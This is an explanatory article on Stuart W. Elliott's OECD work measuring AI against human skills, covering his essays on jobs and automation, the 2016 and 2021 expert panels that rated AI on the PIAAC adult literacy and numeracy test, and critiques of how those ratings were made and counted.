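# Stuart W. Elliott's OECD work on measuring AI against human skills

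## Who is Stuart Elliott, and why does he compare computers with human skills?

Stuart W. Elliott is a senior analyst at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based organisation through which mostly wealthy countries compare their statistics and policies. He leads its project AI and the Future of Skills, which develops measures of artificial intelligence (AI) on scales that also apply to people. The project is based on an argument about jobs that Elliott has made since 2014. For two centuries, machines have taken over tasks and most displaced workers have found other work, because there was still plenty that only people could do. Elliott thinks AI may break this pattern. Whether it does depends on how many people have, or could acquire, the skills that AI lacks, and finding that out requires comparing the skills of machines and people.

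Stuart Elliott came to comparing computers with human skills from economics and educational testing. The OECD's biography, *Stuart W. Elliott*, lists a doctorate in economics from MIT and postdoctoral training in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon University. For ten years he directed the Board on Testing and Assessment of the US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. There he led studies of school tests, "twenty-first-century skills" and occupational certification, according to the author's note to his handbook chapter *Projecting the Impact of Information Technology on Work and Skills* (2017). By 2017 he was an analyst in the OECD's education directorate. The OECD launched AI and the Future of Skills in 2019, and Elliott led it for a time while remaining a scholar at the National Academies.

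### Two scales, one for jobs and one for people

Elliott's comparisons use two existing measuring systems. The first, O*NET, is a database in which the US Department of Labor rates hundreds of occupations on the abilities they require, using a seven-point scale for each ability. To show what the numbers mean, O*NET attaches a sample task, called an anchoring task, to levels 2, 4 and 6. An occupation rated 4 on an ability requires about as much of it as the level 4 anchoring task does. Because the ratings describe jobs, they don't show how many people could do a level 6 task.

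For that, Elliott uses PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers in a representative sample of working-age adults. Most take the test at home, with a trained interviewer present. The questions imitate practical tasks from work and private life. A single scale, from below Level 1 to Level 5, rates both the difficulty of questions and the proficiency of people. A person in the middle of a level answers about 67% of the questions at that level correctly. Someone at Level 3 answers more than 90% of Level 2 questions correctly, but fewer than 30% of Level 4 questions.

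Elliott described two of the literacy questions in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, a 2018 essay in the US policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. One, at Level 3, shows a web page about making international telephone calls and asks when the caller needs a particular calling code. A reader can mostly answer it by searching the text for the code. The other, at Level 4, shows search results for books on genetically modified food, each with a short description, and asks which book criticizes the arguments on both sides of the controversy. No keyword in the question identifies the right book, so the reader has to understand the question and the descriptions. In 2012, half of American working-age adults scored at Level 2 or below, so they could not reliably answer either question. Only 12% reached Level 4 or 5.

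### The 2014 essay

Elliott's first attempt at the comparison used only the scale for jobs. He published it in the same magazine in spring 2014 as *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. He assumed that matching what computers can do to what an occupation requires is a useful guide to which occupations new technology will affect. He also assumed that capabilities appear in research publications long before employers adopt them, often by several decades. Even a simple application like electronic invoicing can take decades to spread fully. If both assumptions hold, a person who reads the research literature now can see roughly what machines will be doing in workplaces a generation later, though not when.

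So he read articles published from 2003 to 2012 in two magazines, *AI Magazine* and *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*. He chose them because their articles describe systems in some detail but are still readable for a nonspecialist, and because magazines of this kind report work that has only just become feasible. To guard against enthusiasm, he looked for the limits of each system, such as the range of topics it could handle.

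Elliott sorted the systems into language (15 articles), reasoning (21), vision (22) and movement (17), with much overlap. For example, a robot that fetched drinks and laundry in an apartment on spoken command was counted under language, vision and movement. The language systems could handle the equivalent of a few pages of text, far less than a lecture or a book. Some reasoning systems did very well within narrow fields. One matched the average score of advanced high-school students on a chemistry exam, and others solved crosswords or played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* at an expert level. Elliott found no broad common-sense reasoning in the articles from the first five years, but in the later ones he found systems that drew on the Web to reason across many topics. Over the same period, robots progressed from walking and kicking a ball to driving in traffic and working out from websites how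 to make pancakes from a mix.

To rate occupations, Elliott grouped the O*NET abilities into two clusters, language with reasoning and vision with movement, and gave each occupation the highest rating that any single ability in the cluster received. One demanding ability was therefore enough to lift an occupation out of the middle band. Even under this strict rule, about 81% of American employment was in occupations that need nothing above level 4. The occupations above that level were mostly in health care, education, science, engineering and law. Elliott then compared the research systems with the anchoring tasks and judged that the systems were also at roughly level 4 in all four areas. In the handbook chapter, a version of the same analysis, he put the share of employment potentially vulnerable to displacement at 82%.

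He acknowledged that this method was rough. A rating scale can miss something a job needs, such as the common sense a receptionist uses to answer an unexpected request, and the method then overstates the danger to that job. It understates the danger when engineers redesign a task so that a machine doesn't need to copy the human skill. The cotton gin, for example, removed seeds from cotton without reproducing the finger movements of people who picked them out by hand. Even a working demonstration may need years of refinement, or a large fall in cost, before any employer wants it.

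A further weakness is that Elliott matched systems to skill levels by his own reading. Where he judged a given robot or program to be "about level 4", a different reader might have placed it a level lower. Middling results in four separate areas also don't show that one machine could do a middling job. One system in his sample could pick up a lettuce, but a program built to pass a chemistry exam could not. Elliott points out that many of the systems combined several capabilities, but each did so for its own task. The 81% is a fair description of what American jobs required, but it is a much weaker forecast of what computers would replace, and Elliott himself called the results "only suggestive".

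### The argument of 2018

Elliott's 2018 essay gives a sharper account of why the comparison matters. He complains that the debate about AI and work has stalled. Technologists cite surprising things that AI can do without placing them in the full range of tasks at work, while economists cite how earlier technologies affected employment without showing that AI will act the same way. Both sides tend to end optimistically, predicting new jobs that involve critical thinking, creativity and social interaction, and calling for better education to prepare people for them. Elliott asks whether this could happen.

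Elliott starts by conceding that an economy can organise itself around whatever work is left for people. Two centuries ago about 80% of the American workforce was in agriculture. Today it is a few percent, and the economy has reorganised around other tasks. In principle, it doesn't matter which tasks remain. An economy could function with machines doing the nonroutine work and people doing the routine work, the reverse of what most analysts expect. Something like this happened in the nineteenth century, when early mechanisation replaced craftwork with standardised tasks.

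Teaching a workforce simpler tasks is fairly easy, but teaching it harder ones is slow and, past some point, may be impossible. Elliott therefore asks whether most people can make the change in skills that AI requires. If they can, AI will probably have effects like those of earlier technologies; if not, "this time will be different".

He then runs the test on literacy, a skill that three-quarters of American workers use every day at work. Suppose that computers come to handle what people at Levels 2 and 3 can read, and that the remaining jobs call for Level 4. How many adults could do them? The shares at Levels 4 and 5 in the essay, from the survey's first round, were these:

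| Country | All adults | Adults with a postsecondary degree |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12% | 24% |
| Finland | 22% | 36% |
| Japan | 23% | 37% |

Finland and Japan show that a country can do nearly twice as well as the United States, and the right-hand column suggests what might happen if everyone had a degree from a good system. Elliott treats 36% or 37% as roughly the limit of what anyone knows how to achieve at scale. Even that may be too high, because people who go on to higher education tend to be better readers to begin with, and extending it to everyone else would probably yield less. The share of American adults at the top two levels also fell between 1994 and 2012.

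The essay takes its estimate of computers' abilities from a 2016 exercise in which 11 computer scientists judged that AI could answer the literacy questions about as well as adults at Level 2, with an upper bound close to Level 3. Whatever the exact rating, the number of people a computer threatens depends on where it falls in the distribution of human ability. Few adults read as badly as Level 1 and few read better than Level 3, so a computer that improves from Level 1 to Level 3 goes from threatening few people to threatening a great many. Because most adults are near the middle of the distribution, even a small improvement there can move a computer past a large part of the workforce.

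Elliott does not claim that literacy alone settles the matter. If computers are at "Level 1" in most other skills, workers displaced from jobs that rely on reading can move into work that uses those skills. He doubts the common view that social skills will provide that work. Most people can recognise a face or answer a direct request, but by 2018 computers could do that too. Computers could not then conduct a sensitive negotiation or win back the trust of an angry customer, but in his experience plenty of people cannot either. He said he did not know whether social skills looked more like Level 1 or Level 3.

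Using a reading test to draw conclusions about creative or critical work is a stretch. Elliott connects the two by intuition, finding it hard to imagine someone doing much critical thinking at work if they cannot answer the question about the books. That seems right for office work but is less obvious for a cook or a carpenter, whose creativity may owe little to reading.

### The economists' reply

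The standard objection is that people have predicted mass unemployment from machinery many times, and the labour market has absorbed the displaced workers every time. Elliott, an economist by training, accepts that it can do so, provided there is enough demand for tasks that only people can do. His main reply in the 2014 essay is that the move out of farming took a century and a half, and a change of the same size in a few decades would be harder to absorb. He adds that many people also find level 6 tasks hard, and that machines will keep improving while people retrain, so machines might become able to do those tasks too.

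Elliott's own point about slow adoption somewhat weakens the argument from speed, because if employers need decades to adopt a new technique, workers and schools have decades to prepare. In 2018 he answered that education also changes slowly, and that ten or twenty years of warning may not be enough.

He also disputes the view of many economists that the workforce has moved steadily into more skilled work. They measure skill by wages and see more people in well-paid jobs. *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) compared PIAAC with a similar international test from the 1990s. Workers at every level of proficiency had become more likely to use literacy on the job, but in most OECD countries the share of the workforce with high literacy had shrunk. The growth in literacy use had come mainly from people with low or moderate proficiency. If that is correct, the adjustments of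 recent decades did not require most workers to become better readers, so the success of those adjustments is weak evidence that a mass improvement in reading is possible now.

Economists would point out that people can stay employed even where a machine outperforms them, if they are cheap enough to employ or the machine is better used elsewhere. Elliott's view in the 2017 report is compatible with this. He expects workers whose skills are no better than a computer's to become "less valuable for many work tasks", which he expects to mean fewer jobs in some cases and lower pay in others.

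The MIT labour economist David Autor offers a different objection. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) argues that AI offers a chance to extend expertise to more workers. Elliott's method scores the person and the machine separately to see which is better, so it leaves out a worker of middling skill who does a harder job with a machine's help. Elliott's own 2014 sample included such workers. One system made call-centre staff substantially better at diagnosing faults in appliances, and another guided insurance underwriters through difficult cases. Autor's objection is a good one, but its force depends on whether the machine continues to need the person. That depends on what people can still add, which is a narrower version of Elliott's question.

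Employment figures so far support the economists' view. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), in a text on the OECD's work, notes that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. *According to the OECD, AI does not destroy jobs*, an Electron Libre report, says the OECD's Employment Outlook for 2026 found a sustained rise in total employment in the regions most exposed to digital technologies. These findings are evidence against predictions of a sudden collapse in employment. They are less relevant to Elliott's work, because he was writing about gradual adoption over one or more decades and the regional result covers digital technology in general. Rising totals also don't show whether the new jobs went to the people who had lost work.

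### What he asks of governments

Elliott supports the usual advice to governments, which is to educate people more, but thinks it will fall short. In an October 2017 blog post, he wrote that no large-scale education policy had brought 80%, or even 50%, of adults above the literacy and numeracy level that computers were then close to reaching. Later results from the adult survey give him no reason to be more hopeful. The Tällberg Foundation summed them up as adult skills "declining or stagnating almost everywhere" in its introduction to *The Brave New World Is Here*, an interview with the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher.

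Elliott mostly asks for measurement. In 2014 he wanted a systematic review, once or twice a decade, comparing computer capabilities with occupational requirements. In 2017 he wanted the assessment extended to every skill people use at work, including common sense, physical movement and social interaction. At the end of the 2018 essay he called on governments to bring in psychologists, who know what people can do; testing experts, who know how ability is spread across the workforce; and educators, who know how far teaching can raise it. He says far less about what a government should do if the measurements turn out badly. He came closest in 2014, when he remarked that if large numbers of people cannot learn the remaining jobs, the country will have to reconsider its reliance on paid work to distribute income and give people a purpose.

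Since 2019 his work has appeared largely through the OECD team, whose documents are only indirect evidence of his own opinions, but they show that the team still uses the argument. On the page for the project, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, which lists Elliott as project manager in 2026, the team asks which human capabilities will be too difficult for AI to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education would let most people develop capabilities beyond AI's. This is almost the same test as in 2018. The team also stresses that the effects on work will depend on adoption, regulation and social choices, which is more cautious than Elliott's 2014 view that the technology had the potential to bring "massive transformation".

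The team has come to ask broader questions about education. In the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), it still stressed the need for skills beyond those of AI, but added that workers need a diverse set of skills, including digital ones, to cope with changing occupations. In 2025, the team introduced the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a set of scales that rate AI against human abilities. Its report suggested that education ministries use them to discuss how learning goals and the role of teachers might have to change. A colleague took this further in the OECD's *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum* (2025), which examines writing as a case and then considers what schools would be for if AI mastered much wider sets of human capabilities. The author thanks Elliott for his "intellectual provocations".

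## How did computer scientists rate AI on a test of adult skills?

Elliott's 2014 comparison depended on his own judgement of how good each research system was. For his next attempt, he asked computer scientists to rate AI using PIAAC, a test of adult skills. The experts looked at each question and judged whether existing AI techniques could answer it. Elliott relied on their judgement because he had no reason to expect that anyone had built a program to take the test. The OECD ran this exercise in 2016 and again in 2021.

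### The 2016 panel

The Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, hosted the 2016 meeting. The foundation hoped the comparison would help define the minimum skills that adults will need to compete with computers. Eleven computer scientists took part, with specialities including language processing, computer vision and common-sense knowledge. They received the test materials in advance and met for two days. They answered Yes, Maybe or No on whether AI could solve each PIAAC question in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers.

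Elliott had to specify how much preparation the imaginary system could have. Most AI techniques need some adapting before they work on a new kind of task, and with unlimited time and money an expert could justify a Yes to many questions. He therefore told the experts to consider only techniques that already existed in the research literature, and to imagine a research team with one year and USD 1 million to adapt them to PIAAC. The team could train a system on similar questions or supply it with specialised vocabulary, but could not invent a new kind of system. A Yes meant that researchers could build a system to answer the question within those limits, even if no product on sale in 2016 could answer it.

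The ratings put computers at about Level 2 in all three skills, according to the OECD's later summary, and more than half of adults in OECD countries score at that level or below. Elliott combined the ratings in several ways to allow for the experts' different views, and his upper estimate was close to Level 3. He emphasised that estimate in an article about the study, writing that AI was close to Level 3 in literacy and numeracy. Only 11% of adults score above Level 3.

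The upper estimate also seems to lie behind the study's best-known finding. PIAAC includes a questionnaire about what people do at work, so Elliott could combine workers' test scores with how often they used the skills. He divided the workforce of OECD countries as follows:

- 62% use the skills every day, at a level that computers are close to reproducing.
- 13% use them every day at a higher level than computers.
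- 25% do not use them every day.

The 13% depends heavily on whether computers are at Level 2 or Level 3. The OECD's later figures, for literacy alone, imply that about 38% of workers read daily at work and score at Level 3 or above, while only 11% read daily at work and score at Level 4 or 5. Elliott's figure is close to the 11%, so he evidently counted workers at Level 3 as ones computers could nearly match. If he had put computers at Level 2, the share of workers ahead of them would have been roughly three times as large.

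Elliott's phrase "close to reproducing" fairly describes that choice. In his foreword, Andreas Schleicher put it more strongly, writing that two-thirds of workers use the skills at a level "on a par with that of computers".

Neither wording is a forecast of job losses. Elliott noted that the PIAAC skills are central to some tasks and peripheral to others, and, as in 2014, he expected adoption to take decades.

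### The 2021 panel

The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 as part of its AI and the Future of Skills project. Elliott led the project, and his colleague Mila Staneva drafted the 2023 report, *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* The new panel also had 11 computer scientists, six of them from the first panel. They rated AI on 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions, but not on problem solving with computers. The limit of one year and USD 1 million still applied. The OECD team asked the experts to imagine one system taking the whole literacy test and another taking the whole numeracy test.

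The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, a chapter of the 2023 report, describes how the team replaced Yes, Maybe and No with a five-point scale. The scale ran from 0% (AI cannot do it) through 50% (maybe) to 100% (AI can do it), with a separate option for "Don't know". The percentages express the expert's confidence. An expert who chose 25% thought that AI probably could not answer the question, not that it would get a quarter of the answer right.

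The team also asked the experts to explain their ratings and, if AI could not handle a whole question, to say which parts it could handle. They did this because the 2016 ratings had shown that AI could fail a numeracy question because of poor vision. One question asks people to count the bottles in a picture of a package. Most adults find it easy, and the arithmetic is easy for a computer, but the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question because the packaging hides many of the bottles and a machine would struggle to recognise them.

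The team adapted the Delphi method for the discussion. In a standard Delphi study, experts give their ratings independently and anonymously, see how the group answered, and rate again until they agree. The OECD's experts had two weeks to complete an online survey, and could write to one another about relevant systems that others might have missed. Each then received a sheet comparing their ratings with the group's average. At a four-hour online meeting, they discussed the questions they disagreed on most. They could revise their ratings afterwards, but none of the 11 did, so the results come from a single round of rating.

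The computer scientists disagreed so much about numeracy that the OECD recruited four specialists in AI's mathematical reasoning. In September 2022, the specialists rated the numeracy questions after receiving a fuller description of the skill and nine sample questions. They also had to describe the AI system they were imagining. Their majority ratings were similar to those of the original panel. All the ratings predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the experts often had an earlier language model, GPT-3, in mind.

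### Two ways to count the votes

The two reports combined the experts' ratings into a single score in different ways. Suppose ten experts rate a question, and six say Yes and four say No. Elliott's 2017 report used the average rule, which gives AI 60% on that question. The 2023 report used the majority rule, which counts the question as solved and gives AI 100%.

The majority rule is also more sensitive to small changes of opinion. If two of the six experts who said Yes switch to No, AI's score on the question falls from 100% to zero under the majority rule, but only from 60% to 40% under the average rule. The OECD team left out questions on which the experts tied.

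The team preferred the majority rule because its results are easier to interpret, as the share of questions that most experts think AI can answer. However, this rule ignores minority opinions. The average rule includes every opinion but can make disagreement look like moderate ability. If half the experts are sure that AI can answer a question and half are sure that it cannot, AI scores 50%.

To apply the majority rule to the five-point scale, the team counted ratings of 75% and 100% as Yes and ratings of 0% and 25% as No. It ignored Maybe and Don't know, which together made up 20% of the answers in literacy. It also recalculated the 2016 results by majority to compare the two years, so the 2016 figures in the 2023 report differ from those Elliott published in 2017.

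### The results in literacy

The OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, another chapter of the 2023 report, gives the 2021 ratings at each level of difficulty and the scores that an average adult would get. With the recalculated ratings from 2016, they are as follows:

| Difficulty of question | Number of questions | AI in 2016 | AI in 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
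| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Whole test | 57 | 55% | 80% | 50% |

By majority view, the experts rated AI only slightly ahead of an average adult in 2016 but well ahead five years later. The OECD team attributes the improvement to large pre-trained language models, which appeared in 2018. Developers train such a model once on a huge body of text and then adapt it to particular tasks. The six experts who served both times raised their combined score even more, from 48% to 85%, so the change in the panel's membership does not explain the rise.

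The largest increase, from 20% to 70% on the hardest questions, is the least certain. The experts reached a majority on only 10 of the 12 questions at that level in 2021, so 70% means seven questions. The increase is smaller under the average rule. The overall figure of 80% is more certain because the experts reached a majority on 54 of the 57 questions. The team got 81% when it gave less weight to unsure answers and 83% when it counted each Maybe as half a Yes.

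The team compared AI with people at different levels by the share of the whole test each would answer correctly. An adult at Level 3 would answer 67% correctly and an adult at Level 4 would answer 86%, so AI's 80% falls between them. Across the OECD countries that took part, 54% of adults score below Level 3, 35% are at Level 3, and 10% are above it. In its summary of the study, the OECD says AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy, though "match or outperform" would be more exact. The experts gave AI 68% on Level 3 questions, almost the same as the 67% that a person in the middle of Level 3 would get.

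### The results in numeracy

The 15 experts who rated numeracy judged that AI could answer about two-thirds of the questions, but they were sharply divided. Their estimate was lower than the 2016 score, a fall that the OECD team itself calls implausible.

By majority, the experts judged that AI could correctly answer 67% of the easiest questions, 75% at Level 2, 63% at Level 3 and 40% of the hardest. People's results fall much more steeply as questions get harder. An adult at Level 2 answers 89% of the easiest questions correctly. AI may do worse on these partly because a simple calculation can come with a picture that is hard for a machine to interpret, as in the bottle question.

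This uneven pattern makes it hard to assign AI a single numeracy level. The team placed it near Level 2 on the easier questions and near Level 3 on the harder ones. Across OECD countries, 57% of adults score at Level 2 or below and 88% at Level 3 or below, so the share of adults AI could match depends greatly on which level is used.

### From test scores to work

*Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the last chapter of the OECD report, uses much the same method as Elliott did in 2017. It first counts the workers who use a skill every day. For literacy, these are the 70% of workers who read at least one kind of material daily, such as emails, instructions, manuals or books. It then checks how those workers score. Some 32% of all workers read daily and score below Level 3, and another 27% read daily and score at Level 3. AI could affect the reading tasks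 of both groups, which together make up 59% of the workforce.

Half of workers do a calculation or similar numeracy task every day. Those who do so and score at Level 2 or below make up 27% of workers, or 44% if Level 3 is included. The team reports both figures because AI's rating fell between Levels 2 and 3.

The literacy figure is close to the 62% that Elliott reported in 2017, even though the experts' estimate of AI's reading had since risen from about Level 2 to about Level 3. The figures are similar because Elliott had already set his cutoff at about Level 3. The claim in 2017 was that computers were close to matching these workers, and by 2023 it was that they had caught up.

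These percentages combine how well people read with whether they read at work, but they leave out how difficult the reading is. A skilled reader who spends the day on simple emails does not count as affected, even though AI could handle them. The team acknowledges this and points out that easy reading is far more common at work than hard reading. About 52% of workers read letters, memos or emails every day, while only 8% read books and 8% professional journals. Leaving out difficulty may therefore make the 59% figure too low.

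This figure is much too high as a measure of threatened jobs. It includes people who read one set of instructions each morning and repair engines for the rest of the day, if they score at Level 3 or below. The team looked at eight other kinds of skill, including writing, organising, influencing people and physical work, and found that 36% of all workers combine daily reading with at least five of them, while fewer than 1% use reading alone. It expects AI to replace workers most easily where a job depends on only one or a few skills. The 20% of workers who combine daily reading with no more than three of the other skills are therefore a better starting point for estimating who is at risk, although the OECD did not publish how many of them read no better than AI.

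### What the OECD concluded for schools

The figures in the 2023 report support Elliott's doubt that education can lift most adults above the level of computers. Finland has the largest share of workers at Level 4 or 5 in literacy, at only 25%. The median country has 10% and would have to double its share to approach the leaders.

The OECD team still recommends raising literacy and numeracy. Its main argument is that people need both skills to learn other things, such as analytic reasoning, whether or not they can read better than a machine.

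The team also suggests that schools concentrate on the parts of reading that AI handles worst. Experts judged that AI could answer 94% of the PIAAC literacy questions that involve finding information in a text, 71% of those that involve connecting different parts of it, and 44% of those that involve evaluating it, for example by judging how credible it is. The team thinks that strengthening people's ability to evaluate texts would give them "an important advantage over machines". But an average adult answers only 37% of the evaluation questions correctly, so AI was already ahead even in its weakest area, and better teaching would first have to close that gap.

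If AI mastered both tests, as the experts predicted it would by 2026, even excellent readers would have no advantage. The team writes that education may then need to shift towards teaching students to use AI systems well. In 2017 Elliott expected most adults' job prospects to depend increasingly on skills that PIAAC does not measure. The 2023 report adds that people may read and calculate together with a machine.

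The team also wants schools to provide diverse skills, which most workers do not yet have. Even in the Netherlands, which does best, 42% of workers have solid skills in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. In nine of the participating countries, fewer than 20% do.

The spread of basic computer skills gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that whole populations can learn something new within a few decades. The team estimates that in 1980 most adults everywhere would have failed PIAAC's basic computer test, which involves tasks such as using a mouse and scrolling through a page. When PIAAC tested adults between 2011 and 2018, fewer than 7% in countries such as Norway and New Zealand lacked these skills, but more than 40% did in Peru. However, scrolling through a page is much easier than reading at Level 4.

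## How far can the expert ratings be trusted?

The numeracy results give the best reason to doubt the method. By majority, the 2016 panel judged that AI could answer about 80% of PIAAC's numeracy questions. In 2021 the figure fell to 66%, even though the experts said in discussion that AI's numeracy had probably changed little. The fall was steepest on the harder questions, at 19 percentage points for Level 3 and 35 for Level 4 and above. The OECD team also found a fall when it used the average rule and when it counted each Maybe as half a Yes, so the choice of counting rule does not explain it.

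### Why the numeracy ratings fell

The experts disagreed mainly because they were imagining different machines. They were told to picture one system for the whole test. Some took this to mean a machine that could reason about numbers as flexibly as a person, and rated it low because no such machine existed. Others treated each question as a separate problem and asked whether engineers could train a program to solve it.

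One of the disputed questions is how much a salesperson can claim for her last trip, given her logbook of miles travelled. The claim is the miles multiplied by a rate, plus a fixed daily amount. Experts who rated AI high on this question said that an existing question-answering system could learn the task from enough similar tables. Those who rated it low accepted that this might work for the logbook, but doubted that the same system could also handle the maps, graphs and pictures in the other 55 questions.

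The experts' designs for such a system differed in the same way. One optimist proposed a program that would recognise the type of question and pass it to another program trained only on that type. The experts thought this was possible with enough data but would fail if the questions changed slightly. Some of the experts who gave low ratings were thinking of a single model that learns from text and images together, a technique still in development at the time. As a result, the 15 experts' average ratings covered almost the whole scale, with five between 0% and 20% and four between 80% and 100%.

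Vasile Rus, a specialist in language processing at the University of Memphis, moved furthest. He explained that in 2021 he had assumed a much more general system than in 2016. These are the average numeracy ratings of the six experts who served on both panels:

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Arthur Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
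| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

The ratings from these six alone suggest that AI improved. Their mean rating rose from 58% to 67%, and without Rus it would have risen from 56% to 80%. By majority vote, they raised AI's score on Level 3 questions from 54% to 93%, and on the hardest questions from 20% to 60%. Six people are too few to establish a trend, and the OECD team found no statistically significant change in their average ratings. But the comparison shows how much the change of panel contributed to the overall fall, since four of the five lowest raters in 2021 were newcomers.

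The 2016 panel may also have rated AI too generously. Little research existed then on problems like PIAAC's, and three or more experts were unsure about roughly half of the numeracy questions, compared with 18% in 2021.

The majority rule made the results even more erratic. In 2021, on average, only 62% of the experts who gave a definite answer on a numeracy question sided with the majority, down from 74% in 2016. On the harder questions, a single vote usually decided whether AI passed. PIAAC has only six numeracy questions at Level 4 and above, and the experts reached a majority on five of them, so AI's score of 40% means it passed two of those five. If the OECD had required a two-thirds majority, it would have had a verdict on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions.

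The team then recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning. They said they understood what kind of system to rate, but their ratings still differed widely, with one giving mostly low ratings and another mostly high ones. They largely agreed about the technology, and this time the problem was the imaginary year of development. Research was moving so fast in 2022 that three of the four expected a year's work to be enough to solve the test. The fourth rated the techniques as they stood, though he too thought AI would probably solve the test within a year.

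The full panel also agreed more than its scores suggest. Both camps seemed to accept that engineers could solve the test with a collection of narrow programs but could not yet build a machine with general mathematical ability. The 66% combines high ratings for the narrow programs with low ratings for general ability, so it is a poor estimate of either.

### How firm is the rise in literacy?

The experts agreed more about literacy. The average majority was 78%, and at least two-thirds of those with a definite view agreed on 48 of the 57 questions. But average ratings ranged from 46% for the most pessimistic expert to 100% for the most optimistic. Those ratings would place AI's reading in 2021 anywhere from slightly below the average adult's to above that of someone at Level 4.

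Many of the experts were also unsure. On about 40% of the literacy questions, at least three of the 11 answered Maybe or Don't know, leaving at most eight to form a majority. When the team dropped those questions, the results stayed roughly the same, although AI's score on the harder questions fell somewhat.

The statistical case for a rise since 2016 is weaker than the OECD team makes it sound. The team calls the increase in the experts' average ratings significant, with a p-value of 0.08. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if nothing had really changed, and researchers normally require it to be below 0.05. The team's test statistic (t = 1.5, with 20 degrees of freedom) gives 0.08 only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a fall. That is hard to justify, because the numeracy ratings from the same exercise did fall. A two-sided test gives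 about 0.15. The team's test also treats the two panels as separate groups, although six people sat on both.

A second test compared those six experts' ratings with their own earlier ones and gave a p-value of 0.05, which again fits a one-sided test. The two-sided value would be about 0.10.

AI's reading almost certainly improved. Language models made large gains on benchmarks in those years, and five of the six returning experts raised their literacy ratings. Rus was the exception, for the same reason as in numeracy. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the figure of 25 percentage points comes from two panels of 11 people recommended by colleagues and social scientists. Different recommendations could have produced a noticeably different number.

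### Objections to using a human test

A person who passes a reading test can usually read other texts of similar difficulty, but a machine may have learned only the test, a problem known as overfitting. The experts agreed that engineers could train systems to solve most PIAAC literacy questions one at a time, but such systems would have no practical use beyond PIAAC. Some thought certain questions needed only "shallow" processing, in which a program picks the passage whose wording best matches the question without interpreting either.

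The OECD team replies that overfitting affects every test of AI, and that it tried to reduce the risk by telling experts more about the skills behind the questions. Overfitting does affect every test, but knowing this doesn't help anyone who wants to know what a PIAAC score means for office work. Giving the experts more information was reasonable, but guarding against overfitting means asking about general ability, and the experts could not agree on how general the imaginary system should be.

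Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, sat on both panels. In *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2023), he discusses a program for university mathematics whose developers claimed a success rate of 81%, a figure he calls "highly misleading". The program wrote code to work out each answer. If the result was wrong, it looked for similar solved problems and tried again, a step that requires someone to have the right answer already. In one of the two examples he examines, Davis thinks the program was closely imitating code from its training data.

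A broader version of the objection is that human tests should not be used to measure AI at all. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls the practice "fundamentally misleading". It criticises a set of specialist questions, such as translating an ancient script on a Roman tombstone. PIAAC is less vulnerable to this criticism because its questions imitate things people do at work, and a machine that can reliably fill in an expenses claim is useful whatever else it can or cannot do.

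Human tests also depend on abilities they don't measure because nearly everyone has them, such as the vision needed to count the packaged bottles. In an example from Davis's paper, someone pours water into a cylinder, adds a solid cube of rock and asks how high the water now stands. Solving this requires the common-sense knowledge that rock keeps its shape and displaces water, which people know so well that they don't notice using it. Davis wrote that, at the end of 2022, no AI system could reliably solve elementary problems of this kind. He was not writing about the OECD exercise, but his argument helps explain why a panel might rate AI low on sums that any adult can do.

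Some of the experts wanted to list the abilities each question requires and rate AI on each one. The OECD team decided against this because the experts would first have had to agree on the list. The team did plan to add tests of basic abilities, such as spatial memory, from research on animals and young children.

This objection matters more for some uses of the rating than for others. The bottle question is a bad measure of a computer's arithmetic. But if an employer needs someone to count bottles, a machine that cannot see them cannot do the job, so the low rating is correct.

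The experts also disagreed about the development budget in the literacy assessment. The optimists said that raising it from USD 1 million to more than USD 10 million would be enough to build a system that mastered the literacy test. The pessimists thought a larger budget wouldn't help, because a general system needed new breakthroughs. Some experts later suggested replacing the fixed sum with a budget on the scale of a major commercial project. The OECD team concluded from the second numeracy round that the development period should be shorter. That would bring the ratings closer to what AI can do at the time of the rating, which Elliott's comparison with workers requires.

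The OECD team fully accepts the last objection, that AI can be capable of a task without being adopted for it. This limits what can be inferred about jobs from the ratings, but it is no reason to think the ratings are wrong.

### The forecasts for 2026

Both panels also made forecasts for 2026, though only Davis, Forbus and Graesser did so in 2016. By majority, they expected AI to answer 91% of Level 3 literacy questions and 80% of the hardest ones. For numeracy, the figures were 86% and 40%. The 40% forecast was lower than the full panel's rating of what AI could already do in 2016, because these three were the panel's strongest sceptics about numeracy. In 2021, the majority of the panel's 11 members expected AI to solve every question in both tests by 2026, and the four mathematics specialists expected the same for numeracy.

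The obvious way to check the forecasts is to give the PIAAC questions to a current model. Without those results, the forecasts have to be judged from other tests. The OECD has tested models from the GPT family, which powers ChatGPT, on questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that both versions beat the average student in reading. Actual answers are better evidence than opinion, but beating the average 15-year-old is much easier than answering every question on an adult test correctly.

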